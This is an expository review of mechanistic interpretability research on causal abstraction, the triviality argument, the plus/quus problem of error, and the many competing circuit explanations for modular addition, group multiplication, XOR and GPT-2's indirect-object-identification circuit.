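Researchers most often test causal abstraction with an interchange intervention, which sets a variable to the value it takes on a different input. In a network, this is activation patching, but the researcher also makes the matching swap in the algorithm and compares the results.

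The algorithm (a + b) + c has the intermediate variable S = a + b. On the input (1, 2, 3), S is 3 and the output is 6. On a second input, (10, 20, 30), S is 30. If we run the algorithm on the first input but set S to 30, the output is 30 + 3 = 33. The rival algorithm a + (b + c) has the intermediate variable T = b + c, which is 5 on the first input and 50 on the second. Setting T to 50 on the first input gives 1 + 50 = 51.

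Three small networks each add up their hidden units to produce the output. All three return a + b + c on every input, so we can't tell from their outputs which algorithm they run. The table shows what happens when we run each network on (1, 2, 3) but replace the values of some hidden units with those from its run on (10, 20, 30).

| Network | Hidden units | Units copied | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
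| P | a + b, and c | First | 30 + 3 = 33 |
| Q | a, and b + c | First | 10 + 5 = 15 |
| Q | a, and b + c | Second | 1 + 50 = 51 |
| R | a, b, and c | First and second | 10 + 20 + 3 = 33 |
| R | a, b, and c | Second and third | 1 + 20 + 30 = 51 |

Network P matches (a + b) + c, and Q matches a + (b + c). No translation of Q's hidden layer would make Q match the first algorithm as well, because the layer lacks the information needed for S. The inputs (1, 2, 3) and (1, 3, 2) both put Q's hidden units in the state (1, 5), although a + b is 3 for the first input and 4 for the second.

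Network R matches both algorithms. If we group its first two units, their sum behaves exactly as S should, and if we group the last two, their sum behaves as T should. But R adds all three numbers in a single step, without first computing a + b or b + c. So even with simple groupings, an algorithm can get a perfect score on interchange interventions without being the only one that does. Méloux and colleagues found the same thing when they enumerated the algorithms that fit small Boolean networks. R passes more tests than Q because it retains more information about its input, and a much more general result depends on the same property.

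### The triviality argument

Philosophers met this problem long before anyone applied causal abstraction to neural networks. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that nearly any physical object implements any finite automaton, an abstract machine that moves between a fixed set of states according to rules. The argument runs as follows:

1. An object implements an automaton if some map from its physical states to the automaton's states makes the two sequences of states agree.
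2. Any map is allowed.
3. An ordinary object, such as a rock, is in a different physical state at each moment, because its temperature and the positions of its atoms keep changing.
4. For any sequence of automaton states, we can therefore write down a map that makes the rock's history agree with it.
5. So the rock implements every automaton.

Suppose the automaton alternates between A and B, and the rock passes through the states r₁, r₂, r₃ and r₄. If we define A as "r₁ or r₃" and B as "r₂ or r₄", the rock goes through A, B, A, B. The same rock would match A, A, B, B under another definition.

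David Chalmers replied in 1996 that the first premise is too weak. An automaton's rules also specify what would happen if it were in a different state or received a different input, but Putnam fitted his map only to what the rock actually did. Chalmers saw that matching these rules isn't enough for automata whose state is a single undivided item, because an object containing a clock and a dial could still satisfy this requirement. He therefore also required the automaton's state to have several parts, each corresponding to a separate part of the object, with matching causal relations among the parts. Causal abstraction makes this idea precise by replacing "what would happen if" with interventions and parts with groups of variables.

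It still doesn't escape triviality if the second premise stands. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that any algorithm is an abstraction of any network under five assumptions, provided that the translation can be any reversible function applied layer by layer. Their interventions are interchange interventions, including nested ones in which the copied value comes from a run that was itself under intervention. The assumptions are:

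1. The possible inputs are countable, as all finite strings of text are.
2. No two inputs produce the same state in any layer. Network Q fails this condition.
3. From each layer, some state of that layer leads to each possible answer.
4. The network has enough units, in the right order, to give each variable of the algorithm its own, with at least one left over in every layer.
5. The network gives the right answer on every input.

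Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights meet the second assumption with probability 1, if one ignores rounding error. They concede that the third can fail in principle, since some language models may be unable to produce certain tokens. None of the assumptions requires the network's workings to resemble the algorithm's steps.

In the proof, the match comes from building the algorithm into the translation. The network only has to keep its inputs distinct and be able to give each answer. The inputs are countable and the real numbers are not, so the translation can give each new coordinate a value that identifies the whole input. Any variable of the algorithm can then be read from any coordinate. An interchange intervention replaces one coordinate with its value from another input, which produces a mixture that doesn't occur in an ordinary run. The translation can map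 this mixture back to any network state that no other mixture uses. We work out what the algorithm would answer after the swap and choose an unused state from which the network gives that answer. The third assumption guarantees that there are enough of these states.

### Aligning an algorithm with an untrained network

An existence proof does not show whether anyone could find such a translation in practice. Sutter and colleagues looked for one with distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to adjust the translation until the network's outputs under interventions match the algorithm's. They measured interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interventions on held-out examples for which the two outputs agree. They compared three kinds of translation. The simplest left the neurons as they were and searched for suitable groups of them. The second was linear, in effect a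 rotation of the layer. The third was a reversible neural network, which can bend the space as well as rotate it.

The main task was to decide whether (x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄), where each x is a list of four numbers. With linear translations, accuracy fell substantially in the last layer of a trained three-layer network, which would suggest that the two equality judgements are easy to locate in the earlier layers and hard to locate in the last. With reversible networks as the translations, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer. Even on networks with random weights, the most complex translations scored over 80%.

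One algorithm, which stores a copy of x₁ and computes the answer from it, stayed at about 50% accuracy with every kind of translation, roughly what guessing would achieve on a yes-or-no question. With 1,000 training examples, the reversible network scored over 99% on those examples, but with 1,280,000 it did not get above 55% even on its training data. Sutter and colleagues conclude that it lacked the capacity for the function the theorem describes. This was the only one of the three algorithms tested on this task for which reversible networks failed to learn the theorem's translation, although Geiger, Harding and Icard write that reversible networks could not learn the theorem's translations.

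The researchers also tried IOI on Pythia models with between 31 and 410 million parameters. Their algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether a prompt follows the ABBA or the ABAB pattern (Wang and colleagues call the latter BABA). It answered with the first name for ABBA and the second for ABAB. Only the two larger models learned the task, but when the translations were reversible networks, the algorithm fitted even untrained models of every size perfectly.

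The theorem doesn't cover a model that can't do the task, because its fifth assumption requires correct answers. Such a model can still get a perfect score because the accuracy measures its output after the researcher intervenes. The translation is trained to make the network produce the algorithm's answer after a swap, so it can learn to write that answer into the network's state. A high score then shows that the intervention can steer the network, which may never use the variable on its own.

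### Replies to the triviality argument

The most common response is to restrict the translations, usually to linear ones. This is partly for convenience and partly because each component of a network begins by multiplying its input by a matrix, so it can easily use information that a linear function can extract. The next layer may not be able to use information that takes a ten-layer network to extract.

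In an experiment with a known answer, linear translations did well. Sutter and colleagues used two ways of computing the same logical function, where p, q and r are three equality judgements:

(p and q) or (q and r)

q and (p or r)

One network was trained to follow the first procedure and another to follow the second. With linear translations, the procedure the first network was trained on scored perfectly in the second layer, and the rival procedure scored about 75%. In the second network, the trained procedure also scored perfectly and the rival scored about 65%. Using reversible networks as the translations almost removed the difference in both cases. But the training had placed the intermediate values in specified neurons, which guarantees that a linear translation can find them. The experiment therefore shows that linear translations can recover an algorithm stored in that form, but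 not that they would recover one stored differently.

Researchers disagree about whether language models store variables non-linearly. Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences and found that they used a non-linear code. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no case in which a pretrained large language model stores a causal variable non-linearly, while Sutter and colleagues cite work on curved arrangements, such as the days of the week lying on a circle. Linear translations were sometimes more accurate on IOI than the model itself, so they too may partly learn the task. Network R satisfies two algorithms even without a translation.

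Another response is to require that the match generalise. In the main IOI experiment, the test sentences were new, but the names in them could also occur in training. When the researchers used separate sets of names for training and testing, the match with the untrained 410-million-parameter model failed even with complex translations. For the trained model, translations using reversible networks still scored perfectly, and linear ones scored reasonably high. The translation for the untrained model had apparently encoded facts about particular names. This is the study's clearest evidence of a real difference between the trained and untrained models, and it concerns the range of inputs the match covers. The outcome of such a test depends heavily on what counts as a new input, because the spurious match had already passed a test on unseen sentences.

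Geiger, Harding and Icard rely on generalisation too, but as a test of explanation rather than implementation. They are willing to accept that a network implements any algorithm that some translation reveals, since a researcher who has the translation can control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they argue that not every such implementation explains the network's behaviour, because an explanation should also predict what the network will do on untried inputs, and a contrived translation is unlikely to help with that. They cite Huang and colleagues, who used variables located by linear translations to predict how a model would handle variants of a task. For example, if the task is to judge whether a price lies between two numbers, a variant might give the price in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

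This reply avoids triviality by giving up part of the algorithm reading. "The model follows this procedure" becomes easy to establish, and the substantive claim is that the procedure predicts the model's behaviour well over a stated domain. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, take a stricter view of implementation, in which a successful alignment is necessary but not sufficient for the model to run the algorithm.

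A third option is to allow any translation but penalize complexity. Any reasonable penalty would exclude the translation in the proof, which needs a separate entry for every mixture of inputs. The Pythia experiments suggest that the complexity needed for an accurate translation indicates what a model has learned. An eight-layer reversible network fitted the algorithm to the 410-million-parameter model at every stage of training, even before the first step, so its accuracy gave no information about what the model had learned. Translations with one or two layers became perfect only later in training, and linear ones came close only in the fully trained model.

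No principle determines how to weigh a translation's accuracy against its complexity. A linear translation with 90% accuracy and a two-layer one with 100% may favour different algorithms. Interpretability researchers earlier debated the same trade-off for probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict some property of the input from a network's internal state. A powerful probe can memorise the answer, while a weak one can miss information the network uses. According to Sutter and colleagues, that debate produced several ways of measuring the trade-off but never settled it.

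### Plus, quus and the problem of error

All of these replies assume that we can tell when the network departs from the algorithm. When it does, we can also ask whether it is running that algorithm badly or running another one well.

The standard example comes from Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Imagine someone who has never added numbers as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, "quus":

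x quus y = x + y if both x and y are less than 57, and 5 otherwise

All her past answers fit both functions, so the sceptic asks what fact about her makes 125 the correct way to continue and 5 a mistake. According to Kripke, her dispositions (how she would answer if asked) don't provide that fact, because she is also disposed to make errors, and her dispositions alone don't determine which answers are errors.

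Part of this problem disappears with a neural network, because a researcher can run it on 68 and 57 instead of inferring its answer from past cases. If the domain is small, she can run every input. Whether she can tell if the network's behaviour follows plus or quus depends on which inputs she has tested.

The problem of error remains. If the network answers 5, it may be adding and have made an error, or it may be computing quus correctly. Looking inside the network helps to some extent. If it stores its answers in a table, it isn't adding. Suppose instead that we find a component that responds whenever a number is 57 or more, and that activating it on 2 + 3 × 10 or any other small sum changes the answer to 5. Then the network contains a general threshold rather than a quirk limited to one pair of numbers.

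Now suppose the rest of the network computes 125 and this component overrides it. Removing the component restores addition on every input. One researcher calls the component a fault in an adding machine, and another calls it the part of a quus machine that handles large numbers. They agree on every weight, every output and the result of every intervention. With full access to the internals, they can rule out many candidate algorithms, but they still have no standard for deciding whether the network's answer is an error.

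Under the strict form of causal abstraction, the network computes quus, because quus matches it on all inputs. Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss a parallel case with the equality task, in which a network treats one unequal pair as equal and gives the wrong answer. A variant algorithm that includes this exception fits perfectly, so strictly speaking the network implements the variant. But if researchers revise the algorithm every time it disagrees with the network, no internal state ever misrepresents anything. This is awkward because, on many philosophical accounts, a state represents something only if it could also misrepresent it.

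They still suggest some reasons to prefer the simpler algorithm. A general habit of attributing simple algorithms may lead to better predictions, and the wider system that contains the network may treat the odd answer as a mistake and tend to correct it. Both are reasonable grounds for choosing a description, but the first concerns the description's usefulness and the second depends on something outside the network. Kripke similarly argued that a physical machine malfunctions only relative to the program its designer had in mind. A language model has no such program. Its training rewarded it for predicting text, including the wrong sums that people had written.

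In circuit research, a score below 100% can have more than one explanation. In the experiment with the two logical procedures, the wrong procedure scored about 75% in one of the networks. If researchers had tested only that procedure, they might have reported that the network follows it with some errors. A claim that a model runs an algorithm imperfectly is credible only if rival algorithms score lower and something explains the exceptions.

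GPT-2 small made many more errors on the IOI task when an extra sentence repeated the correct name. The three-step procedure attributed to the IOI circuit has no name left to output on these prompts, so the task errors are not clearly errors in running the procedure. The model still preferred the correct name on most of these prompts, and running the procedure correctly would not explain that either.

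## Small networks in which every input can be checked

If a task has only a few thousand possible inputs, a researcher can run a small network on all of them and check whether a circuit explanation holds for each one. The remaining question is whether a different explanation would fit equally well.

### Addition on a circle

The strongest case for the algorithm reading is modular addition, which keeps only the remainder after dividing a sum by a fixed number, the modulus. A clock face adds modulo 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock it is 1 o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. Each input is a pair of numbers from 0 to 112, so there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 inputs. They trained the network on 30% of the pairs and tested it on the rest. It memorised the training pairs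 first, and its accuracy on the test pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network places the numbers around a circle and adds them by rotation. Let w = 2πk/113, where the whole number k is a frequency. The number a sits at the angle wa, so consecutive numbers are k steps apart on a circle of 113 steps. The procedure is as follows:

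1. The embedding converts a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention and MLP layers combine these to get the cosine and sine of the summed angle:

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

3. For each possible answer c, the output weights compute

   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

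   which is 1 if c is the right answer and less than 1 otherwise.
4. The network adds up these scores over several frequencies, and the answer with the highest total wins.

A full turn brings an angle back to where it started, so the network needs no separate step to take the remainder.

One frequency would be enough in principle, but the right answer would score only slightly higher than some wrong ones. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer, because 14 × 8 = 112 is one step short of a full turn of 113. The network mainly used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At the other four, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, 0.819, 0.986 and −0.418. If all five counted equally, its total would be 1.4, compared with 5 for the right answer.

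The evidence covers each step. The weights that turn the MLP's 512 neurons into logits consist almost entirely of ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. Along the ten corresponding directions in the neurons' activity, the sines and cosines of w(a + b) explained 93% to 98% of the variance. Each of 433 neurons closely followed a quadratic formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. Replacing those neurons with their formulas raised the loss (the error that training minimises) by 3% and left the accuracy unchanged.

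Ablations also supported the explanation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%, so what the explanation left out was slightly harmful to the network's performance. Few circuit studies have evidence this detailed, with a formula for every step and a check on every possible input. But other researchers soon found a different procedure that gives the same answers.

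### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named the procedure above the "clock" in *The Clock and the Pizza*, and compared two kinds of network that add two numbers, a and b, modulo 59. One was a standard one-layer transformer. In the other, they fixed the attention so that the network always weighted the two numbers equally. The clock has to multiply a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b, and learned attention makes this easy. The network with fixed attention used a different procedure, which they called the "pizza".

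A pizza network also places the numbers on a circle, but then it takes the point halfway between a and b. The coordinates of this midpoint are

½(cos(wa) + cos(wb), sin(wa) + sin(wb)) = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The second factor on the right is a direction at half the angle of the sum. The first factor determines how far the midpoint is from the centre, and it can be negative, which puts the midpoint on the opposite side. All pairs with the same answer therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre. The regions closest to each line look like two opposite slices of a pizza. To get from the half angle to the full one, the network can use absolute values, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and the units of an MLP compute absolute values easily. The resulting logits differ from the clock's by one factor:

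Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

A clock face shows the effect of the extra factor. The sums 0 + 1 and 10 + 3 both give 1, and both midpoints lie in the same direction from the centre. But the midpoint of 0 and 1 is 97% of the way from the centre to the rim, while that of 10 and 3 is only 26% of the way, so the pizza algorithm's answer is less certain for 10 + 3. The sums 3 + 9 and 4 + 10 should give 0 and 2, but both midpoints are at the centre, so the pizza algorithm can't distinguish them using one circle, although the clock algorithm can.

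With an odd modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite on a circle, but nearly opposite pairs cause the same problem. Using several frequencies compensates for this, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the pizza network's embedding, the network got 32.8% of the sums right. With three circles it got 91.4% right, and the intact network got all of them right.

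Several measurements help tell the procedures apart. Gradient symmetricity compares how the logits respond to small changes in the embedding of a and in the embedding of b. In a pizza, the logits depend only on the average of the two embeddings, so the responses are the same. Distance irrelevance is the average spread of the correct answer's logit among pairs with the same difference a − b, divided by its spread over all pairs. A low value means that the distance between the two numbers largely determines how confident the network is.

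| Measurement | Network with fixed attention (pizza) | Standard transformer (clock) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with three circles | 91.4% | 100% |

These networks behave the same only in that they give the same answers. Their logits differ, so a researcher could tell the networks apart from the logits, which are all that distance irrelevance uses, without looking inside. Recording only whether each of the 3,481 answers was right would not distinguish them.

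The fit of a formula is a less reliable guide to which algorithm a network uses. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) calculates that the clock's formula explains 81% of the variance in the logits of an ideal pizza network, and the pizza's formula explains 81% for an ideal clock. The pizza's formula has an extra factor, |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which averages 2/π and whose square averages ½, so a constant in its place captures (2/π)² / ½ ≈ 0.81 of the variance. A researcher who tried only the clock formula on a pizza network might therefore mistake it for a noisy clock. In the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, the clock formula explained 95% of the variance, more than the 81% expected for a pure pizza network.

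Even for a task with 3,481 inputs, the two procedures that researchers understand well, clocks and pizzas, account for a minority of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained. Only 34% of their one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, and the share was between 6% and 12% for transformers with two to four layers. The others used lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for future study. As the researchers increased the strength of learned attention, networks changed from pizzas to clocks, and some in between may combine the two.

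### One abstract algorithm or several

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clocks and pizzas are two versions of one more abstract algorithm. They model it on the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders for smaller moduli. Suppose the answer to a sum modulo 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The numbers below 91 with the first remainder are 3, 10, 17 and so on, and those with the second are 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists, so the answer is 10.

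Numbers with the same remainder form a coset. A prime modulus such as 113 can't be split up in this way, so McCracken and colleagues define approximate cosets, sets of numbers that lie close together on the circle for some frequency. They model each neuron in the first layer as the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b, and prove that such a neuron fires only when the answer lies in a particular approximate coset. Numbers that are close together on one circle are spread out on another, so combining a few frequencies singles out one answer.

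They also prove that the number of frequencies needed for a comfortable margin grows with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, when the modulus is 113, four random frequencies are enough to give at least an even chance that the right answer beats every other by a tenth of its own score. Twelve are enough for a modulus 10,000 times larger. The number of frequencies in their trained clocks, pizzas and MLPs closely followed a logarithmic curve.

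This account replaced a stricter one that failed. McCracken and colleagues had expected networks to use the theorem itself whenever the modulus had factors. But a network often had only one frequency that matched an exact coset, alongside others that matched none, and the neurons for both kinds looked alike. The researchers therefore loosened the description until it fitted all the networks. They accept that clock and pizza circuits may compute the features in very different ways, and compare this to breadth-first search, a method of exploring a graph that remains the same algorithm whichever data structure a programmer uses.

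A later paper by an overlapping team, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), makes the stronger claim that networks with fixed and with learned attention implement the same algorithm, and that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice". The team analysed the inputs to the first layer of neurons. If each input is the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b, and the phases of the two waves have the same distribution, the inputs at one frequency must form either a disc, like the pizza's midpoints, or a torus (the surface of a ring), which keeps a and b separate; neither shape is the clock's circle. The team found a disc in both the clock and the pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had released, and hundreds of newly trained networks followed the same pattern.

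This is good evidence that the two networks start out alike, but not that they are alike throughout. The disc describes the MLP's input, while Nanda and colleagues found that the MLP's output contains the products the clock requires. The differences in the earlier table also remain. But the clock network's distance irrelevance was 0.85, whereas the networks in *Grokking Can Be Steered* scored between 0.976 and 0.990. Distance therefore had some influence on the supposed clock too, and the two networks may differ only in degree.

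Whether they run the same algorithm depends on how much detail counts as part of the algorithm. The pizza network with fixed attention fits all of these descriptions:

| Description | What it adds to the predictions |
|---|---|
| It adds modulo 59 | The answer to every pair |
| It combines approximate cosets | The number of frequencies grows slowly with the modulus |
| It averages points on circles | Confidence is low for nearly opposite numbers |
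| It mainly uses frequencies 3, 17 and 44 | Which pairs those are |

These descriptions are compatible with one another, but "clock" and "pizza" are not, because they are equally detailed and give different intermediate values. Under a coarse enough description, any two networks that add correctly run the same algorithm, so a claim that two networks share an algorithm is incomplete until it specifies which intermediate values they must share.

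The apparent complexity of a network's procedure also depends on the mathematical terms used to describe it. Researchers who looked for ordinary waves in networks that multiply modulo a prime found all frequencies, which suggested a messier procedure than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this result to the choice of waves. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, so two numbers can be multiplied by adding their exponents. For example, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so 2 × 4 is 3⁶, which is 1. The multiplication network has only a few frequencies when measured with waves over the exponents instead of the numbers, and it runs something like the addition procedure.

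### The dispute over group multiplication

The numbers used in modular addition form a group under that operation. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into a third. The 120 permutations of five objects form another group, in which combining two permutations means carrying out one after the other. A network with one hidden layer can learn the results for all 14,400 pairs, and three teams have explained how it does so.

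Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the network multiplies matrices. A permutation of five objects can be written as a 5 × 5 grid of zeros and ones, and multiplying two grids gives the grid for the combined permutation. With these grids, the network would score a possible answer by multiplying the result by the inverse of that answer's grid and adding up the diagonal. The sum is the number of objects that end up where they began, so it reaches 5 only for the right answer. The networks instead use more compact matrices, known as irreducible representations, with the same result. The researchers supported this account with four lines of evidence.

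In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied the same task and found that the network works by elimination. Suppose it has to combine two permutations, x and y, with y applied first. One neuron might test whether the combination moves object 1 to place 2. The input it receives from y depends only on where y sends object 1, and the input from x depends only on which place x sends to place 2. If those two places are the same, the inputs cancel and the neuron does not fire. Otherwise, it can fire and raise the logits of all permutations that do not move object 1 to place 2. The researchers tested this account with causal interventions, and the results agreed with it.

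That agreement turned out to be weak evidence. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, repeated the interventions on a network for which the coset account could not be true, and the results went in the same direction. They also checked both accounts against the weights and found that both were right about individual neurons, whose weights are combinations of the entries of one matrix and are also constant over cosets. But Chughtai and colleagues had not explained how the neurons multiply the matrices, and the coset account allowed many choices of weights, including some that would not solve the task.

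The explanation that Wu and colleagues propose specifies how the neurons fit together. In the simplest case, the network has five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and each permutation shuffles them. There is a neuron for every ordered pair (b, b′) of these vectors, 25 in all. If ρ(x) is the matrix for x, the logit for answer z is

−Σ bᵀρ(z)b′ × max(0, bᵀρ(x)v − vᵀρ(y)b′)

where the sum runs over all the pairs and v is a direction that all the neurons share. If a pair is missing or the neurons have different directions, the argument that the right answer wins no longer holds. The explanation also solves an old puzzle. Networks learn one kind of four-dimensional matrix much more often than another of the same size, and Wu and colleagues point out that a complete circuit needs 25 neurons for the common kind and 100 for the rare one.

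Wu and colleagues compared the accounts by calculating how much accuracy each could guarantee without running every input. Their own account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 trained networks, while the coset account gave no guarantee for any of them. They acknowledge that such a failure is not strong evidence against an explanation, because turning an informal account into a proof involves choices that may be too pessimistic.

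Wu and colleagues' account settles part of the dispute by showing that the earlier accounts described two properties of the same neurons. But they claim to understand only about half of the networks. The rest also solve the task and have both properties, yet many lack some of the pairs or have no shared direction. McCracken and colleagues have since conjectured that networks use approximate cosets for every group, though they had not tested groups of intermediate complexity.

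### Counting every explanation of a logic gate

In the cases so far, researchers found rival explanations one at a time. Méloux and colleagues used networks so small that they could enumerate the candidates. Their main example computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each. XOR can be built from simpler logic gates in several ways, and the intermediate values differ:

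| Inputs | A or B | A and B | A and not B | B and not A | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One procedure computes "A or B" and "A and B", and outputs 1 if only the first is true. Another computes "A and not B" and "B and not A", and outputs 1 if either is true.

The researchers searched both from circuits to algorithms and from algorithms to circuits. In the first search, they ran every possible subgraph with the rest of the network removed and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates that were consistent from layer to layer, and found 45,543, an average of 535.8 per circuit. In the second search, they took two candidate procedures and looked for groups of neurons that matched the procedures' intermediate values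 under interchange interventions. Both procedures fitted the network, with 159 perfect-scoring placements between them after excluding those that only restricted another.

One circuit can have many interpretations. Suppose a neuron adds its two inputs, giving 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four rows of the truth table. It computes "A or B" if we count any value above 0 as true, and "A and B" if we count only values above 1. Now suppose a second neuron is active only on the last row, so it must be "A and B". The first neuron then has to be "A or B", because two copies of "A and B" can't distinguish the first row from the second. But if the network also has a duplicate of the first neuron, at least one of the two must be "A or B" and the other can be either, so there are three consistent interpretations instead of one.

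Spare neurons greatly increase the number of valid explanations. Méloux and colleagues trained networks on various logic gates and enlarged each hidden layer from two neurons to five. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements of algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks for which the search found no valid explanation. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement. The circuit counts are lower bounds because the researchers examined only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

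The totals are higher than the number of different procedures. Méloux and colleagues count one procedure found in two places as two incompatible explanations, and adding an inactive connection to a perfect circuit produces another perfect circuit. The circuit search also establishes only the instance reading, so some of the 85 circuits may contribute little in the intact network. The result for the two XOR procedures is harder to dismiss, because the procedures have different intermediate values and both passed an interventional test on the same network.

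Training a network to compute more gates at once, up to about four, reduced the number of explanations per network, presumably because it left less spare capacity. Adding noise to the inputs reduced the number of circuits but increased the number of interpretations. Choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one candidate. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. The researchers could not enumerate the circuits in the earlier layers, so this count is a lower bound for the whole network only if those layers also contain a valid circuit.

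Méloux and colleagues consider whether it matters that different explanations fit the same network. Someone who wants to predict or control a network may be content with any explanation that works, just as physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different entities but predict the same results. That position is reasonable, but it means giving up the claim that the network follows one procedure and not the other.

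Checking every input rules out any procedure that gives a wrong answer somewhere, including rules like quus that depart from addition only for large numbers. It also removes any doubt about whether the test inputs were typical. It can't distinguish procedures that differ only in their intermediate values, and testing every intervention is much harder than testing every input. For addition modulo 113, there are about 163 million ways to choose one input to run and another to copy an internal value from, and the algorithm reading implies a result for each. XOR has only 16 such combinations, and even there 159 placements of two different procedures had a perfect score.

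## What happens to a circuit when the prompts change

To find out whether a circuit holds beyond the prompts used to find it, researchers compare it with the full model on new prompts. They have to choose which ones, because they can't run the model on, for example, every sentence in which one person gives something to another. Some researchers choose prompts that should break the procedure the circuit is thought to follow, and others search ordinary prompts for the ones on which the circuit does worst.

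### Repeating the correct name

Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small makes more errors when an extra sentence repeats the correct name, but they tested only the full model's answers on these prompts. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues also tested the circuit. Their "DoubleIO" prompts mention the correct name twice, for example by inserting "Mary was happy" between the two clauses of the prompt about Mary and John. Their "TripleIO" prompts add another sentence, "Mary sat on a bench". They generated 200 prompts of each kind.

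The three-step procedure for IOI, taken literally, removes both names from these prompts and leaves no name to output. Nainani and colleagues also consider a looser version, which suppresses whichever name occurs most often. This version produces a tie on DoubleIO prompts and the wrong answer on TripleIO prompts, where Mary occurs three times and John twice. The table compares these predictions with the logit difference between Mary and John in the model and in the circuit.

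| Prompts | Remove every repeated name | Suppress the most frequent name | Full model | Circuit | Circuit ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Mary | Mary | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.90 |
| DoubleIO | No name left | Tie | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.29 |
| TripleIO | No name left | John | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.59 |

The model and the circuit both favour the correct name on all three sets, so neither follows either version of the procedure. But the model's logit difference falls from 3.484 on the original prompts to 1.227 on TripleIO prompts, which lowers Mary's share of the two names' combined probability from 97% to 77%. The circuit gives her about the same share on both sets. The circuit can therefore do the task, but it describes the model poorly, because its preference for the correct name on TripleIO prompts is two and a half times as strong as the model's.

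Nainani and colleagues trace the difference to the ablation. The IOI circuit specifies what each head does at particular tokens. In the original prompts, the second "John" is the only repeated name, so the circuit keeps the connections from that token to the duplicate token heads, and the ablation cuts the corresponding connections from all other tokens. In a DoubleIO prompt, the second "Mary" is a repeat too, but the ablation has cut the connections that could carry this information. The circuit's heads therefore detect only John's repetition, the S-inhibition heads turn the name movers away from John, and the name movers copy "Mary", which is the right answer. The researchers call this "S2 Hacking", after the label S2 for the second occurrence of the subject.

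The full model has both signals. Its S-inhibition head 8.6 divides its attention about equally between the second "Mary" and the second "John", while in the circuit the same head attends more than twice as much to "John". Heads 7.3 and 7.9 attend mostly to "John" in both the full model and the circuit, which may be why the model still tends to answer correctly. The researchers did not work out what determines which repetition the model suppresses. One clue is that previous token head 2.2 attends mainly to whichever name came first, and the model does better when that name is the correct answer.

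They then searched for a circuit on each new set of prompts and found the same 26 heads both times. The DoubleIO circuit needed ten more connections than the original 110, and the TripleIO circuit needed twenty more, all from the extra mentions of Mary. These connections make the circuit worse at the task because they signal that Mary is a repeat. On TripleIO prompts, they also bring the circuit's logit difference much closer to the model's, from 259% of it to 79%. On DoubleIO prompts, they bring it only slightly closer, from 129% to 77%.

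Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalises "surprisingly well". This is true of the list of heads but not of the connections. The result for the heads supports the view that GPT-2 small normally uses them for a wider class of prompts than the original one. The three-step procedure doesn't explain the model's behaviour on that wider class, because the model's output clearly favours one answer where the procedure gives none.

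### Circuits tied to token positions

S2 Hacking is possible only if a circuit treats the same head differently at different token positions. Most automated methods don't allow this, because they keep or remove an edge at all positions together, usually based on the sum of its scores across them.

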